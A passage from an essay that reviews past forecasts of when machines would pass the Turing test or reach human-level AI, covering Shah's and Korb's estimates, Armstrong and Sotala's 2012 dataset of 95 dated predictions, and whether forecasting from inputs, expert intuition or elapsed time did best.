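Their answers about money look worse. When asked to imagine an extra $100 billion of funding ($1 billion on some forms, because of a typing error), they moved their dates by only a few years. Several thought that so much money would slow progress by drawing researchers into administration. Many believed that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. In support, respondents cited Japan's Fifth Generation project, a well-funded effort that had failed.

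Events went differently, because the models that passed came out of a steep rise in spending on computing power. The experts could fairly reply that in 2009 no known method improved so much with scale, so a crash programme then might have spent its money on a great many stored replies.

### Five years and five hundred

In January 2009 a reader told Shah that *Popular Science* was taking bets on whether a program would beat the Turing test that year. Shah wouldn't put money on it, and noted that the Loebner rules were changing. But she would "probably bet" that a program might reach the 30% mark in four or five years if the 2008 rules stayed exactly the same. She gave no calculation, but she had organised the contest and was analysing its transcripts.

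Her forecast of five years was very close for an offhand guess. Goostman scored 29% in 2012 and 33% in June 2014, five months after the five years ended.

The forecast was also about the easiest of the targets, and it could have come true without any progress. A program that fooled judges 25% of the time, as Elbot did in 2008, would have a 20% chance of fooling ten or more out of 30. With several programs in each contest and several contests, one of them might well have reached the target by luck. Shah understood how close programs already were to the target, which helped with this forecast but had little bearing on when a machine would match a person.

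Korb wrote his estimate in response to the announcement about Goostman. He considered every date before 2029 "just silly" but thought that Kurzweil at least had a real argument. He objected that hardware improves quickly while software does not. The computer scientist Fred Brooks had written in 1986 that there was no "silver bullet" for programmers' productivity, and Korb saw none in 2014 either. Modelling a brain with about 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, would take a software project many orders of magnitude larger than any so far. Korb therefore found 500 years a far more reasonable estimate than 15.

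Nobody has modelled a human brain in software, so the figure is untested. But Korb offered it as an answer to when machines would come close to human intelligence, as if modelling the brain were the only way to get there. Eleven years later, machines matched people in five-minute conversations without a brain model. Those conversations were not the "genuine" Turing test he had in mind, and he might say that the long expert version has still not been done.

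Korb's reasoning fails where he infers that a complicated machine would take a long time to program. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed in 2025, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, about one for every 250 synapses in Korb's estimate. The two aren't equivalent, so the ratio is only a rough guide to size. The training procedure set those numbers, not programmers, so slow progress in writing software was much less of an obstacle than he expected. Korb did allow that he might be wrong, remarking that in Turing's time he might have said the same thing about the Internet.

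### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

These are only a few selected cases. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a much larger collection of 257 predictions made since 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the future of AI, had gathered them from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities, which is a broader goal than passing the Turing test.

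Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the year with a 50% chance if the forecaster had named one, the midpoint if the prediction was a range, and the median expert's date if it summarised many opinions. Where someone had predicted only partial AI or only superintelligence, he used that date without adjusting it. This makes the dates easy to compare, but it hides how unsure the forecasters were and mixes predictions about somewhat different goals.

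The dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Of the 95 dates, 34 (36%) fell between 16 and 25 years after the forecaster made the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala took this as weak support for the old joke that AI is always about 20 years away. They found no support for another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

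The paper is best known for concluding that experts and non-experts make indistinguishable predictions. It places 21 of 62 expert dates and 13 of 33 non-expert dates in the 16-to-25-year range. But AI Impacts later found that this comparison rested on a misreading of the spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The dataset didn't record who was an expert, and the column they had used seems to have described the kind of argument behind each prediction. The claim about expertise therefore fails, but the overall 36% still holds because it doesn't depend on how the forecasters are divided.

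Armstrong and Sotala also looked at the 15 predictions that had already failed, and found much the same spread of waiting times as in the rest. They suspected that recent forecasters were repeating old mistakes. The suspicion is reasonable, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. A prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had arrived, so the failures leave out recent forecasts with long waits. Forecasts with the same waiting time can also have very different chances of being right. Anyone who said "in 15 to 25 years" between 2000 and 2010 named a period that included 2025. That was correct as a forecast of a five-minute pass, although the same answer had been wrong in 1960.

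Some experts predicted a longer wait than 20 years. A 1972 survey, which AI Impacts lists under Donald Michie's name, asked 67 people in AI and computer science about human-level AI. Their median answer was 50 years, or 2022.

Armstrong and Sotala gave a better reason to distrust these forecasts, one that doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Experts tend to judge well when they do the same task repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Someone forecasting human-level AI does it once or twice and may wait decades to find out. They also distinguished progress by "grind", meaning hard work and money, from progress by insight. People can often estimate how long grind will take, but it is hard to predict when an insight will come.

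Armstrong and Sotala's example of an insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They took its age as a hint that it "probably isn't right on the cusp of being solved", a cautious argument from elapsed time. The hypothesis was then 153 years old, and Alpöge proved it with Claude 14 years later, in November 2026. Under Gott's rule, the chance of a proof within 14 years would have been about 8%. Armstrong and Sotala's more useful advice was that any such forecast would need very wide error bars.

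### Whether the method mattered

Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 was four years later than the five-minute pass of 2025. The experts' median forecast of 2040 was 15 years late, and the median from Laplace's rule, 2067, was 42 years late. By this measure, Kurzweil's forecast, which was based on growing inputs, was the most accurate, followed by the experts' forecast, based on intuition, and the Laplace forecast, based on elapsed time.

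The count overstates Kurzweil's accuracy, because he was forecasting a much harder test. If no machine can pass the bet's two-hour interviews until 2035, his forecast will have been too early. Other people who reasoned from inputs were also too early. Turing's estimates of memory and programming labour pointed to about 2000, and around that time Mahoney thought the problem was nearly solved.

Korb also based his forecast of 500 years on an input. He and Kurzweil both assumed that machines would pass by modelling the brain. Their dates were nearly five centuries apart because Kurzweil expected better scanning and computing to make the software manageable, while Korb expected the software to delay a pass. A trend in inputs gives a date only when combined with a belief about which inputs the goal requires and how much of each, and in each of these forecasts that belief was the doubtful part.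 Forecasting from elapsed time alone requires no such belief because it ignores inputs, so it couldn't have reflected their faster growth after 2010 either.

A handful of forecasts can't establish which method is best, particularly when most of their scores depend on one event. Suppose someone in 2008 had used trends in computing to give a pass by 2025 an 80% chance. That is less than four times the chance given by Laplace's rule, so the pass would be only modest evidence that forecasting from trends was better. Kurzweil's side of the bet includes no probability, so the same calculation can't be done for him.

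Luck is also hard to exclude. If 20 people each picked a year at random from a century that included 2025, there would be about an 85% chance that at least one came within four years of it. Kurzweil did give reasons, and the growth in computing he predicted was real. But his bet is still famous partly because it may yet come true, while trend forecasts that expired long ago are much easier to overlook.
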